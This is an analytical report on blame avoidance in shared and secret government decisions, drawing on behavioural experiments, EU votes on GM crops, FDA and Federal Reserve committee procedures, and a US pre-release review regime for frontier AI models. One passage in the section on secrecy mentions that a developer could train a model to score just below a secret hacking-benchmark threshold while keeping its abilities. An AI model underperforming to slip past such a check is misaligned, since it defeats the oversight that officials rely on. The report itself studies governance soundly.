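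When A chose the unfair split directly, A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. Players seemed to expect this, since 56 per cent of those in A's position delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17 per cent when it was not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, because enough people in B's position chose the unfair split. When other students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second, and the victims did not start punishing delegators more.

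In another version A could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. When the die chose that split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. Delegating to the die reduced the blame on A, but by much less than delegating to a person did. A mechanical pass mark on a hacking test may therefore protect an official from blame less than an expert who exercises judgement would. The comparison is loose, because a test score is not random and people may think it sensible to follow one.

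Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair outcome. On this measure, A gets little blame for delegating to someone who might well have been fair, and much more for delegating to someone sure to be unfair. By the same logic, a president who gave release decisions to a panel known to approve everything would get more blame for a bad release than one who chose a panel that might have refused.

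Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that delegating shifted blame even when the intermediary had no fair option to choose. Victims punished a person less for delegating than for acting directly, and they punished intermediaries who could only pick between two unfair outcomes. People don't seem to look closely at what an intermediary was able to do, so government testers might be blamed for a model's release even if they couldn't block it.

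Committees are harder to punish accurately because several people act at once. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson gave five decision-makers unequal numbers of votes and some money to divide between themselves and a larger group. One of the five proposed a split, which a majority had to accept. Each member of the larger group then had 30 points for reducing the decision-makers' earnings, at no cost to themselves. The experiment had 96 participants and four sessions of 20 rounds each.

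When the split was unfair, about 80 per cent of the responses targeted the proposer, regardless of how many votes anyone had. A proposer with 2 per cent of the votes received about a fifth of the punishment, while a non-proposer with the same share of votes received almost none. The person with the most votes was also punished heavily. Among the others, having more votes made little difference, and the power to veto a proposal brought no extra punishment.

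A follow-up with 24 participants tested whether people were reasoning about the proposer's bargaining power. In some rounds a rejected proposal left everyone with nothing, which put pressure on the others to accept it. In other rounds a rejected proposal led to an equal split, so the others could safely reject it. In both cases, the proposer of an unfair split received 13 to 15 points of punishment, compared with about two for each of the others. In an online survey of 1,004 people in Britain, respondents also expected group decisions to end up closer to what the proposer wanted. Duch and colleagues conclude that people use a rule of thumb: whoever made the proposal had the most influence.

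People notice who cast the pivotal vote when they can watch the voting. *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* describes an earlier experiment in which three people voted one after another, and the losers punished the pivotal voter significantly more than the others. Committees that announce only a total do not show the public whose vote was pivotal.

All these experiments were about greed, with small sums at stake and clear rules about who could do what. An official who clears a model that turns out to be dangerous has usually made a mistake rather than taken someone's money, and people may forgive that more easily. The results are therefore better evidence of how people divide blame within a group than of how much they will blame the group overall.

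### How the European Union authorises genetically modified crops

The European Union's votes on genetically modified (GM) crops provide an unusually clear record of what governments do when they can leave a risky decision to somebody else. A company that wants to sell a GM crop in the EU needs permission. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, the European Commission drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft under a procedure known as comitology.

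A qualified majority is at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Commission must adopt a draft if such a majority supports it and cannot adopt it if such a majority opposes it. Without a qualified majority either way, the committee has given "no opinion". The draft can then go to an appeal committee of more senior representatives, and if they deadlock too, the Commission decides.

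The Commission can't leave an application undecided. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) explains that the company has a right to an answer within a reasonable time. The EU's General Court had already found that the Commission broke its duty in one case by not pursuing an application further after a deadlock.

The same review gives the votes on several crops that companies wanted farmers to grow in Europe.

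| Year | Crop | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON810 maize | 10 | 1 | 4 | Majority in favour |
| 2007 | Amflora potato | 10 | 11 | 6 | No opinion |
| 2009 | 1507 maize and Bt 11 maize | 6 | 12 | 7 | No opinion |
| 2014 | 1507 maize (informal vote) | 5 | 19 | 4 | No opinion |

In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize but lacked the votes to block it under the majority rule then in force. From the start of the current GM food law until the review in April 2015, governments never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM crop, whether for planting or for food and animal feed.

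Such deadlocks are rare elsewhere. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) counts 36 among the 1,726 opinions EU committees gave in 2015, or about 2 per cent. They are concentrated in sensitive fields such as food safety. Sending a dispute to the more senior appeal committee seldom resolved it. That committee also gave no opinion in 36 of the 40 cases it received between 2011 and 2015.

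Abstentions make deadlock more likely because an abstaining country still counts towards the total. Suppose 12 of 28 countries vote for a crop, 9 vote against and 7 abstain. The supporters have 43 per cent of the countries and fall short. If abstentions were excluded, they would have 57 per cent, enough if they also had the required share of the population. A government can therefore help send the decision to the Commission by abstaining, without taking a side.

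In 2016 the same thing happened with the weedkiller glyphosate. Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, complained that when countries could not agree, "the Commission is forced by Parliament and Council to take a decision". In 2017 the Commission, which wanted governments to "assume their responsibilities", asked the EU's legislators to change the rules so that abstentions in the appeal committee would not count, the Commission could call in ministers after a deadlock, and each country's vote would be published.

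Campaigners thought the Commission was the one dodging responsibility, a charge Greenpeace made about the reform in the title of *Commission revises EU decision making rules in move to avoid blame*. Opponents of GM crops also interpreted the deadlocks differently from the Commission. After a deadlocked vote on a type of cotton and a type of maize, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament issued a press release, *GMOs again fail to secure Member State support*, welcoming the fact that most governments had "refused to give their backing". The same vote left the Commission free to approve both crops.

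### Whether governments were avoiding blame

The simplest alternative explanation is that governments sincerely disagreed about GM crops. A rule that requires support from 55 per cent of countries, representing 65 per cent of the population, will produce deadlock whenever opinion is fairly evenly split, even if everyone votes honestly.

There is good evidence of sincere opposition to GM food. A European survey in 2010 found that people tended to see it as unsafe and of no benefit to them. Nine countries had used emergency powers to ban the only GM crop that farmers could still legally plant. *Who's Responsible for This?*, a paper on blame avoidance in French GM policy, reports that France has gone further and long refused to comply with EU rules in this area. A government that only wanted to avoid trouble would probably not defy the EU.

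Sincere opposition is a less convincing explanation for the votes on animal feed. The EU imported more than 60 per cent of its plant protein in 2013, mostly soya from countries where nearly all the crop was genetically modified, and livestock farmers depended on these imports. More governments usually supported GM feed products than opposed them, but never enough to approve one. Only one country had used its emergency powers against any of these products. Governments that voted against GM feed could count on the Commission to approve it, so their farmers kept their supply and ministers could tell voters that they had opposed GM feed.

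The emergency powers required scientific evidence of a serious risk, so governments that disliked GM feed may have thought a ban would fail in court. But nine countries had used the powers on GM crops for planting, which were subject to the same requirement.

Abstentions are the strongest evidence of blame avoidance, because a government that sincerely opposes a crop can vote against it. But a coalition government may also abstain because its parties disagree, and a country that grows no maize may abstain because it does not care. Sincere opposition seems to explain most of the votes against planting, while blame avoidance probably explains part of how governments vote on feed. A law passed in 2015 offers a way to check, because it lets a country ban the planting of an authorised crop on its own territory. A government worried only about its own fields therefore no longer needs to block approval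 for everyone. If such governments kept abstaining or voting no, that would look more like blame avoidance.

The GM records show the Commission blaming governments more clearly than they show governments blaming the Commission. *Multilevel blame games* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl, 2020) found blame going both ways over migration. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl collected 480 statements, reported in nine European newspapers, in which policymakers blamed someone for one of three disputed policies. They expected national governments and EU bodies to blame each other, except where the accuser's own side was plainly the one carrying out the policy.

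| Policy | Who carried it out | Share of governments' blame aimed at the EU | Share of EU bodies' blame aimed at the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border control | An EU agency | 77% | 36% |
| Asylum | National governments | 20% | 7% |
| Welfare rights for EU migrants | Required no active measures | 87% | 4% |

On migration, both sides blamed each other most freely over welfare rights, where nobody had to be seen carrying out the policy. GM authorisations are similar, since a government has to do very little once the Commission has approved a product. If the pattern holds beyond migration, a shared approval decision should lead the parties to blame each other more than a shared decision that an agency must visibly carry out.

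The public may not believe these accusations. Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues argue in *European Blame Games* that public debate weeds out implausible ones, so that blame moves towards those who were really responsible. Blame spread across the EU as a whole in only three of their ten case studies. It settled on particular governments in four and on EU institutions in three. The cases show that a complicated decision need not hide the people who made it, but not how common each pattern is, because they were chosen to compare different arrangements. By this argument, the Commission should get most of the blame for GM approvals, because it makes the decision after a deadlock. Governments that abstain would then be protected more by having handed over the decision than by confusion about who made it.

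### Deadlines and default outcomes

A shared decision needs a rule for deadlock, and in the EU the rule is that the Commission decides. The European Committee of the Regions, which represents local authorities, wanted the Commission to approve a GM product only if a qualified majority of governments had voted for it. A deadlock would then have kept the product off the market. Greenpeace and several other groups asked for much the same rule for all potentially hazardous products.

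Some proposals for frontier models have the opposite default. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* says the delay to GPT-5.6 left it unclear when the 30 days in the June order start and what justifies an extension. It recommends a maximum period after which the developer may release the model. To restrict the model for longer, officials would have to cite a specific legal power and explain their reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework with a similar rule. The Commerce Department's centre would have to test each model, but the developer could release it if the tests were late. The paper warns that this testing requirement would be only as effective as the centre's capacity allowed.

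That is a serious weakness for an office with such a small budget. Politicians could disable the gate by underfunding it, without ever having to clear a dangerous model themselves. Testers who had doubts about a model could also let the time run out, since that would be easier to defend than signing off on it.

The safety problems of drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines suggest that deadlines can distort decisions even without automatic release. If a model were released automatically unless officials objected by a deadline, they would be under pressure to find grounds for objecting in time instead of pressure to approve in time. Automatic release would suit a model that is probably safe, but it would be dangerous for one whose tests take longer than the deadline allows.

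Suppose the United States set up a committee of five that needs four votes to clear a model and four to refuse it, so two abstentions are enough to cause a deadlock. The committee faces total blame of 8 for clearing a model that does harm and 4 for refusing a safe one. A deadlock is easier to defend, so it brings blame of 2 if the model is then released and does harm, and 0.2 if a safe model stays unreleased. Members share the blame equally, so the size of the committee cancels out as before.

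| What happens after a deadlock | When members prefer a deadlock | The model goes out if its risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | Whenever the risk is below 67% | 67% |
| The model stays unreleased | Whenever the risk is above 2.4% | 2.4% |
| The commerce secretary decides | Always | 33% |

The last figure assumes that nobody blames the committee for passing the decision to the secretary, who faces the full blame of 8 and 4. Changing only the default moves the threshold from far below the public's 10 per cent to far above it. A model with a 20 per cent risk would be released under two of the three rules, although the public would be better off without it.

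The result depends heavily on how much people blame the committee for a deadlock. If they blamed it as much for letting a dangerous model out by default as for approving one, the threshold under automatic release would fall from 67 to 33 per cent. The August 2026 criticism of the White House suggests that they might well do so.

The experiments by Duch and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The committee could require one named member to propose a decision and explain it before anyone votes. The public would know whom to hold responsible, and that member would have good reason to read the test results. But the proposer would be in much the same position as an official deciding alone, and would have any bias that comes with that position.

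### Many American offices and no vote

American officials share decisions about frontier models mainly through overlapping roles. The table shows what each office could say if a released model did serious damage.

| Task | Office | Available defence |
|---|---|---|
| Design the secret hacking benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The other two agreed to it |
| Decide which models it covers | NSA Director | The label neither permits nor stops a release |
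| Test models for the government | Commerce Department's testing centre | It can only advise |
| Ask a developer to limit a release | National Cyber Director and White House science office | The developer chose to release the model |
| Restrict a model by law | Commerce Department's export-control bureau | It was never asked to approve releases |

Each office is responsible for one piece of the release, and none is responsible for the whole. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of it. They prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure with no dictator can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. A better division of duties among American offices might therefore eliminate voids, but it could not make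 every participant responsible for the same thing.

The roles also keep changing. Horizon points out that the June order gives no task to the National Security Council, which traditionally coordinates security policy inside the White House. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to say why the order gave the testing centre no role. An outsider who wanted to blame someone for a bad release would first have to find out who was in charge at the time.

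Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites a Politico report that named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, including the treasury and commerce secretaries, the White House staff secretary and a policy assistant. Chris Fall, the head of the testing centre, was not among them but held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on what happened.

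This is what the model predicts when many people share the blame and nobody has much reason to study the evidence. But politics may explain it better. In April the White House had removed Collin Burns, the researcher chosen to run the centre, after four days, partly because Burns had worked at Anthropic. Officials who distrusted the centre would have ignored its tests even if one of them had decided alone. They also had less than a day to act on Amazon's warning.

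Overlapping authority has some advantages. It gave Amazon's chief executive a senior official to call when the company thought it had found a flaw, regardless of what the testers had concluded. It also let officials on the other side intervene. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing for terms more favourable to industry. With a single gatekeeper, a mistake in either direction would have been harder to reverse.

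The experiments on group decisions suggest that people mainly blame the proposer and the most powerful participant. In the usual American case, the developer proposes a release and officials merely fail to object. If that holds, people will blame the developer and the president for any harm, and the officials in between will escape most of the blame. When the government restricts a model, the official who signs the letter is the proposer and takes the complaints about lost competitiveness. The arrangement therefore dilutes blame for harm much more than blame for holding a model back. In the earlier example with five officials, such uneven sharing raised the threshold.

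This would make officials lenient until someone made one of them personally answerable for the danger. The Fable episode fits this pattern, since officials acted only after Amazon's chief executive personally warned Bessent. But one episode cannot establish the pattern, and the warning also gave officials new information, which could explain why they acted.

Lutnick asked every relevant part of the government to approve the release of GPT-5.6, which turned a loose collection of offices into something like a chain of sign-offs. Any office that approved would have found it harder to say later that the release had been somebody else's job. But OpenAI would also have found out more easily which office was delaying the release.

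## What changes when the decision is anonymous or secret

Officials who share a decision still risk blame if outsiders can find out what each of them did. Secrecy removes some of that risk. Officials can hide who made a decision, how each person voted, the reasons and test results behind it, or the criteria a product had to meet, and they can hide one of these without hiding the others.

| What outsiders cannot see | Example | What they can still see |
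|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | Anonymous referees who review papers for a scientific journal | The editor's name and, for the paper's author, the referees' reasons |
| **How each member voted** | EU committees on GM crops, whose records give only totals | The result, the voting rule and the food safety authority's assessment |
| **The reasons and results** | The order that took Fable offline, for which officials cited a threat they did not describe | Commerce Secretary Lutnick's name on the letter |
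| **The criteria** | The secret hacking benchmark under the June order | The NSA Director's duty to apply it |

Even when a vote is anonymous, the public can blame a named body. When governments deadlock over a GM crop, campaigners complain about the Commission, and the governments that abstained can escape notice. An official can also be named while the basis for their decision stays secret. For example, the NSA Director decides which models the June order covers, but the order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) has officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". After an attack, critics could accuse the Director without being able to check whether the accusation was fair.

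Secrecy can also hide much more from people who might blame officials for an attack than from people who might blame them for a delay. A developer knows when officials are holding back its model, but the public may never learn that officials tested it.

The five-step chain from an attack back to an approval gives a rough idea of the effect. With a 70 per cent chance at each step, the expected blame for a harmful approval was about 1.7. If secret test results cut the chance of the last step, showing that the official should have expected the harm, to 20 per cent, expected blame falls to about 0.5. The threshold then rises from 11 to 29 per cent for an official who is seldom blamed for refusing, and from 70 to 89 per cent for one who is often blamed. Keeping the results from the public but not from the developer should therefore make officials more lenient. But it can hurt a careful official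 whose tests were reassuring, because the official cannot show them to anybody.

### The case for anonymity and the case against it

The usual argument for anonymity is that people follow the evidence more honestly when nobody can punish them for their conclusion. A career evaluator who thinks a popular model is dangerous might say so in a secret ballot but keep quiet in front of White House officials.

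Secrecy works against only some kinds of pressure. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) uses a distinction that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew in 1791. A secret ballot frees voters who gain or lose only if others learn how they voted, but it changes nothing for voters who gain or lose from the result itself. A doctor who hopes that a drug company will invite them to join its next trial can vote freely in secret. A doctor who owns the company's shares profits from an approval either way, and a secret ballot would only hide their vote from the public. Similarly, anonymity could protect an evaluator who fears the president or wants a job with a developer, but it would not restrain one with a stake in a rival developer.

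Secrecy also has to be compulsory. If members are free to reveal their votes, a president or a company can demand that they do.

Even a compulsory secret ballot can't hide how each member voted when the vote is unanimous. Urfalino and Costa examined 38 votes by six FDA advisory committees between January 2005 and July 2007, and 17 of them (45 per cent) were unanimous. They cite an earlier study of the same committees by Diana Zuckerman, in which 27 of 50 votes on approving or withdrawing a drug were unanimous. These members voted in public, which may have encouraged them to agree. But when they disagreed, the majorities were often large, so Urfalino and Costa think most of the unanimity was genuine.

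The argument against anonymity is that a careless or partisan vote has no consequences for the voter. Officials who share blame with four colleagues already have little reason to read a long test report, and they have even less if nobody can discover how they voted. The FDA rejects secret ballots in one sentence of its voting guidance, because it wants each opinion to be "clearly understood and identified with that expert". Urfalino and Costa add that a secret vote after a public debate would make members look two-faced if the result did not match what they had said.

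Whether public or secret voting works better may depend on who sits on the committee. In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma model members who differ in competence and bias, care about their careers and may abstain. In their model, public voting reduces the biases of competent members, while secret voting reduces those of incompetent ones. Public voting leads to better decisions when biases are large, and secret voting when they are small. Their experimental results were consistent with this. By their reasoning, a panel of political appointees with strong loyalties should vote in public, while a panel of testers with mild leanings might do better in secret.

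### Levy's model of a committee that cares about its reputation

Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, showed that the effect of secrecy depends on the voting rule. In the model, each committee member has some private information about which decision is right, and abler members have better information. Members want outsiders to think they are able. Outsiders judge each member by that member's own vote when votes are public, but see only the group's decision when votes are secret and must judge everyone by it.

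Levy finds that public votes give committee members a reason to stand out. A poorly informed member would usually go along with the expected decision, so a vote against it looks like a sign of knowledge, and an ambitious member may cast one on weak evidence. Secret votes remove most of that reward, and members then follow whatever bias already exists. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, members of a secretive committee vote against it more often, which makes it even harder to pass. Transparent committees are more likely to accept reforms. But Levy also finds that secrecy, combined with the right voting rule, can produce better decisions than transparency.

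The voting rule determines which officials a secret ballot protects from blame. Suppose three officials vote in secret on a model, and outsiders think each was equally likely to vote either way. If all three must agree to release the model, a release proves that everyone voted for it. A refusal proves only that at least one official objected, and the chance that any particular official did is four in seven, or 57 per cent. The ballot therefore protects officials who object but not those who approve. If one vote in favour is enough to release the model, the protection is reversed.

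The table applies this to the two officials from the earlier calculations, on the assumption that a member's blame is proportional to outsiders' confidence about how that member voted.

| Votes needed to clear the model | Confidence that a member approved, after a release | Confidence that a member objected, after a refusal | Threshold if seldom blamed for refusing | Threshold if often blamed for refusing |
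|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 100% | 57% | 1.4% | 22% |
| Two of three | 75% | 75% | 2.4% | 33% |
| One of three | 57% | 100% | 4.2% | 47% |

With public votes, the thresholds would be 2.4 and 33 per cent under every voting rule. A secret ballot therefore makes officials more cautious if approving a model requires unanimity, and more lenient if any one of them can approve it. Lutnick's approach to GPT-5.6 was close to a unanimity rule, though an office that objected could hardly have expected to stay anonymous.

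### When FDA advisers stopped voting in turn

The FDA's advisory committees provide the most detailed evidence on hiding votes. A committee usually has 11 outside experts, who discuss a drug in public and vote on questions from the agency. The FDA follows their advice in about 70 per cent of cases. Until July 2007, members voted aloud one after another. Since then they have voted simultaneously, first by raising their hands and later by machine. They then state their votes for the record and may explain them.

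Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call the FDA committees' new voting method "secret-public". Members vote by machine and cannot see each other's votes until everyone has voted, but the public learns all the votes soon afterwards. The FDA made the change after an embarrassing vote in February 2005, when a committee narrowly favoured keeping the painkiller Bextra on the market and letting Vioxx return. The New York Times then reported that 10 of the committee's 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. The agency's official reason for the change was that early votes might influence later ones, especially in front of a passionate audience.

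The reform protected members from their colleagues' influence for a few minutes but left them open to public blame, since anyone could still look up how they had voted. The results are therefore good evidence about independent judgement but weak evidence about anonymity.

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) compared more than ten thousand votes under the two procedures to estimate how often panellists had followed earlier voters against their own judgement. They estimate that about half of the panellists were willing to do this, and that panellists actually did so in 9 per cent of votes cast in turn. On a committee of 11, that is about one vote per question, which could change the result only if it was close.

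Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou offer a different explanation in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. They collected the transcripts and minutes of 563 committee meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. After the reform, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 per cent to 26 per cent. Members also discussed a wider range of topics, put more of their questions to each other and shared speaking time more equally. Once Chan and Markou controlled for the range of topics, the voting method had no statistically detectable effect of its own on unanimity. They conclude that members who could no longer learn from earlier votes had to find out what their colleagues knew before voting.

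The committees' advice also seems to have improved. After the reform, a smaller share of the drugs they recommended later left the market over safety or effectiveness, or received a boxed warning. The committees did not simply become more cautious, since they recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before. But the FDA tightened its rules on members' financial ties at about the same time, and problems with newer drugs have had less time to appear. Chan and Markou's evidence that discussions changed is stronger than their evidence that better discussions prevented bad approvals.

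*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an older study, examined meetings of one FDA device panel from 1997 to 2005 at which at least one member dissented. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. This is some evidence against herding, because late voters should have dissented less if they mostly copied early ones. But the study left out unanimous meetings, where the heaviest copying would have occurred.

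Members of a panel judging frontier models could easily record a provisional judgement before they hear the treasury secretary's opinion, then discuss the test results and vote simultaneously. They would remain answerable for their votes, but the most powerful person in the room would have less influence over them.

### Exposing what members said

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee provides closer evidence about public scrutiny. In 1993 most of its members learned that the staff had kept transcripts of their meetings. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish transcripts after five years, so members who had thought they were speaking in private now knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

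*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) studied the change by using software to sort members' remarks into topics and comparing meetings before and after 1993 under the same chairman, Alan Greenspan. Hansen, McMahon and Prat expected newer members to react most, because these members still had reputations to build. Newer members did come to the discussion of the economy better prepared, with more figures and a wider range of topics. But in the policy debate, they engaged less with their colleagues and conformed more. The paper also measured how much members' remarks influenced what others said later, and the results suggested that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of frank debate.

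The evidence from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee fits both sides of the argument about anonymity. Publicity made members work harder and speak less freely, even though nobody would read the transcripts for five years, by which time many members would have left. But these members set rates at regular meetings and care about their professional standing as economists. A cabinet secretary who approves one model and leaves office within two years may care much less about a transcript released years later.

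The EU has no comparable evidence, because its governments never had to reveal their votes. The Commission's 2017 proposal to publish each country's vote in the appeal committee never became law. The European Parliament backed an amended version in December 2020, but the national governments did not agree to it in the Council, where they vote on EU legislation. They may have wanted to keep their anonymity, or they may just as easily have objected to other parts of the reform, such as the plan to stop counting abstentions.

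### What the US government stopped publishing

Since June 2026 the American government has made its frontier-model decisions harder to examine, starting with test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Cairncross, had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the June order. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

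The Journal reported this on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable. If officials had published the Commerce Department's reassuring results for that model, they would have had to explain why they were overriding those results three days later.

The pause was meant to cover the 60 days that the order allowed for its benchmark and framework. That period ended on August 1, but ABC News reported in November that the centre had still not resumed publishing. Congress began asking about the pause in August, but a Republican senator, Budd, had already objected. A June 26 letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) accepted that advanced models raise real security concerns, but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd pointed out that the centre's reports had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models, which helped American businesses avoid them.

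The framework for reviewing models is also secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that the White House said it had met its deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials reviewed it the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Some of it leaked at once to Axios, whose sources said that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

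On September 1, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Officials soon produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). They then refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

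The refusal, dated October 30, came with a list of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it.

| Withheld record | Length | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order of May 24, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
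| 28 messages to AI developers, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The 28 messages to developers listed the "trusted partners" the government had cleared for early access to a covered model, which shows that officials made identifiable choices about who got a model first. If one of those partners misused it, the emails would connect the misuse to whoever had cleared that partner. The messages are compatible with a White House official's statement in July that no permission was "required or granted" for releases, because that statement was about the timing of releases and the messages are about customers.

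### Who runs the testing centre

It has also become harder to tell who controls the centre that tests the models. After the White House dismissed its first choice of director in April, Chris Fall took over and left after about three months. Officials confirmed his resignation in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of the centre's parent institute has also been the centre's acting director.

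The plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to Cairncross and Kratsios may have grown out of an earlier arrangement. A Commerce Department official said in the report that Reuters relayed that Lutnick had invited both of them in about April to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross already had some control over the centre when it stopped publishing.

Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Individual evaluators are at risk because an informal superior leaves no formal instructions. If someone at the White House softens a warning and the model later does harm, the report still carries the centre's name, and the evaluator may be unable to prove who changed it. An evaluator who expects this has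 reason to keep private notes or write a vaguer report.

A chart of formal responsibilities would be a poor guide to whom to blame. For example, Axios noted in June that Bessent, who took Amazon's call about Fable, did not directly oversee AI testing.

### Why officials might want secrecy

There are sound security reasons to keep some of this secret. A report on which hacking tasks a model can complete would help criminals choose a model to misuse. A developer that knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its abilities. A list of trusted partners could show a hostile state which companies to attack for access. The government says it drew up these lists from developers' confidential customer records, and it warned in its October letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

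These reasons support secrecy for the benchmark better than for the framework. The June order classified the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about the framework in August, a White House official did not claim that it was classified, and replied that the government was not obliged to "broadcast" unclassified material. By October the government was citing national security to withhold it. The seven pages may quote the classified threshold, or officials may have classified them later. But the order of events suggests that officials decided on secrecy before they settled on national security as the reason.

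The companies in the room on August 4 also knew far more than the public did. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", according to Fortune (2026). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute argued that without the framework or the test results, the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good or see which organisations helped to shape them. An official who fears blame for harm would find this secrecy convenient, because critics could not show that a model had failed a test they had never seen.

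Semafor suggests, as a less sinister explanation, that the government does not yet have a worked-out method to keep secret. The missing definition of "state-of-the-art" supports this but is also compatible with blame avoidance, because officials who published a vague framework would face ridicule. Forlini thinks officials may simply not have wanted outside experts' advice. Allen worries about favouritism, given the administration's record of rewarding and punishing particular companies. Secret criteria would make favouritism easier to conceal.

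The government could help observers tell these explanations apart by publishing how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and what the outcome was, without revealing its methods. It could also resume publishing reports on Chinese open-weight models, such as the centre's May 1 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can download and test those models, so the reports would reveal little. If the halt also covers these reports, security is a weaker explanation for it.

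Secrecy has had mixed results as a way of avoiding blame. By September 10, when CBS News reported that the framework was still hidden, people were complaining about the secrecy itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". But neither McGuire nor the critics of the summer's break-ins named the people secrecy protects best, those who wrote the framework or tested the models.

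### Four ways to disclose more

Governments can make a decision more open in several ways, and these have different effects on what officials fear.

| Form of disclosure | Blame for harm | Competitiveness blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Named sign-off** | Rises sharply for the person who signs | Rises a little, since developers often know already who delayed them |
| **Votes published after a delay** | Rises for members who are still in office or care about their reputations | Rises less, because the developer has usually moved on to a newer model |
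| **Criteria fixed in advance** | Falls for the official who applies them and rises for whoever set them | Falls and rises in the same way |
| **Published reasons for every outcome** | Falls for well-supported approvals and rises for careless ones | Falls for well-supported delays and rises for careless ones |

A named sign-off makes one link in the chain of blame certain, because nobody has to find out who cleared the model. If the other four links each keep a 70 per cent chance of holding, the expected blame for a harmful approval rises from about 1.7 to 2.4. For the official who is often blamed for refusing, the threshold falls from 70 to about 63 per cent, slightly closer to the public's 10 per cent. For the official who is seldom blamed for refusing, it falls from 11 to about 8 per cent, which is too cautious. A signature therefore helps most in an office that developers can already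 pressure. It also gives the signer a reason to read the test results.

Publishing votes after a delay is a compromise between frank discussion and accountability. The five years that the Federal Reserve waits to release meeting transcripts would be too long for frontier models, and most of the appointees involved would have left office by then. After about a year, the public would see the votes as the model was becoming obsolete, when details of its abilities would be less useful to attackers. Officials would still know when they voted that they might have to defend their choice before leaving office.

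Export controls have long used criteria fixed in advance. Tech Policy Press explains that the American government published limits on encryption strength and computer hardware performance so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while it kept its own methods of assessment secret. It could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. An official who followed such a rule could defend either a release or a delay by pointing to it.

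A criterion that stays useful is hard to find. Earlier American proposals set a limit of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Anyone can understand such a limit, and developers know it before training begins. But developers can make a finished model considerably more capable with little extra computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the limit. The blame would then go to whoever chose the number, so officials might set it very low or refuse to set one.

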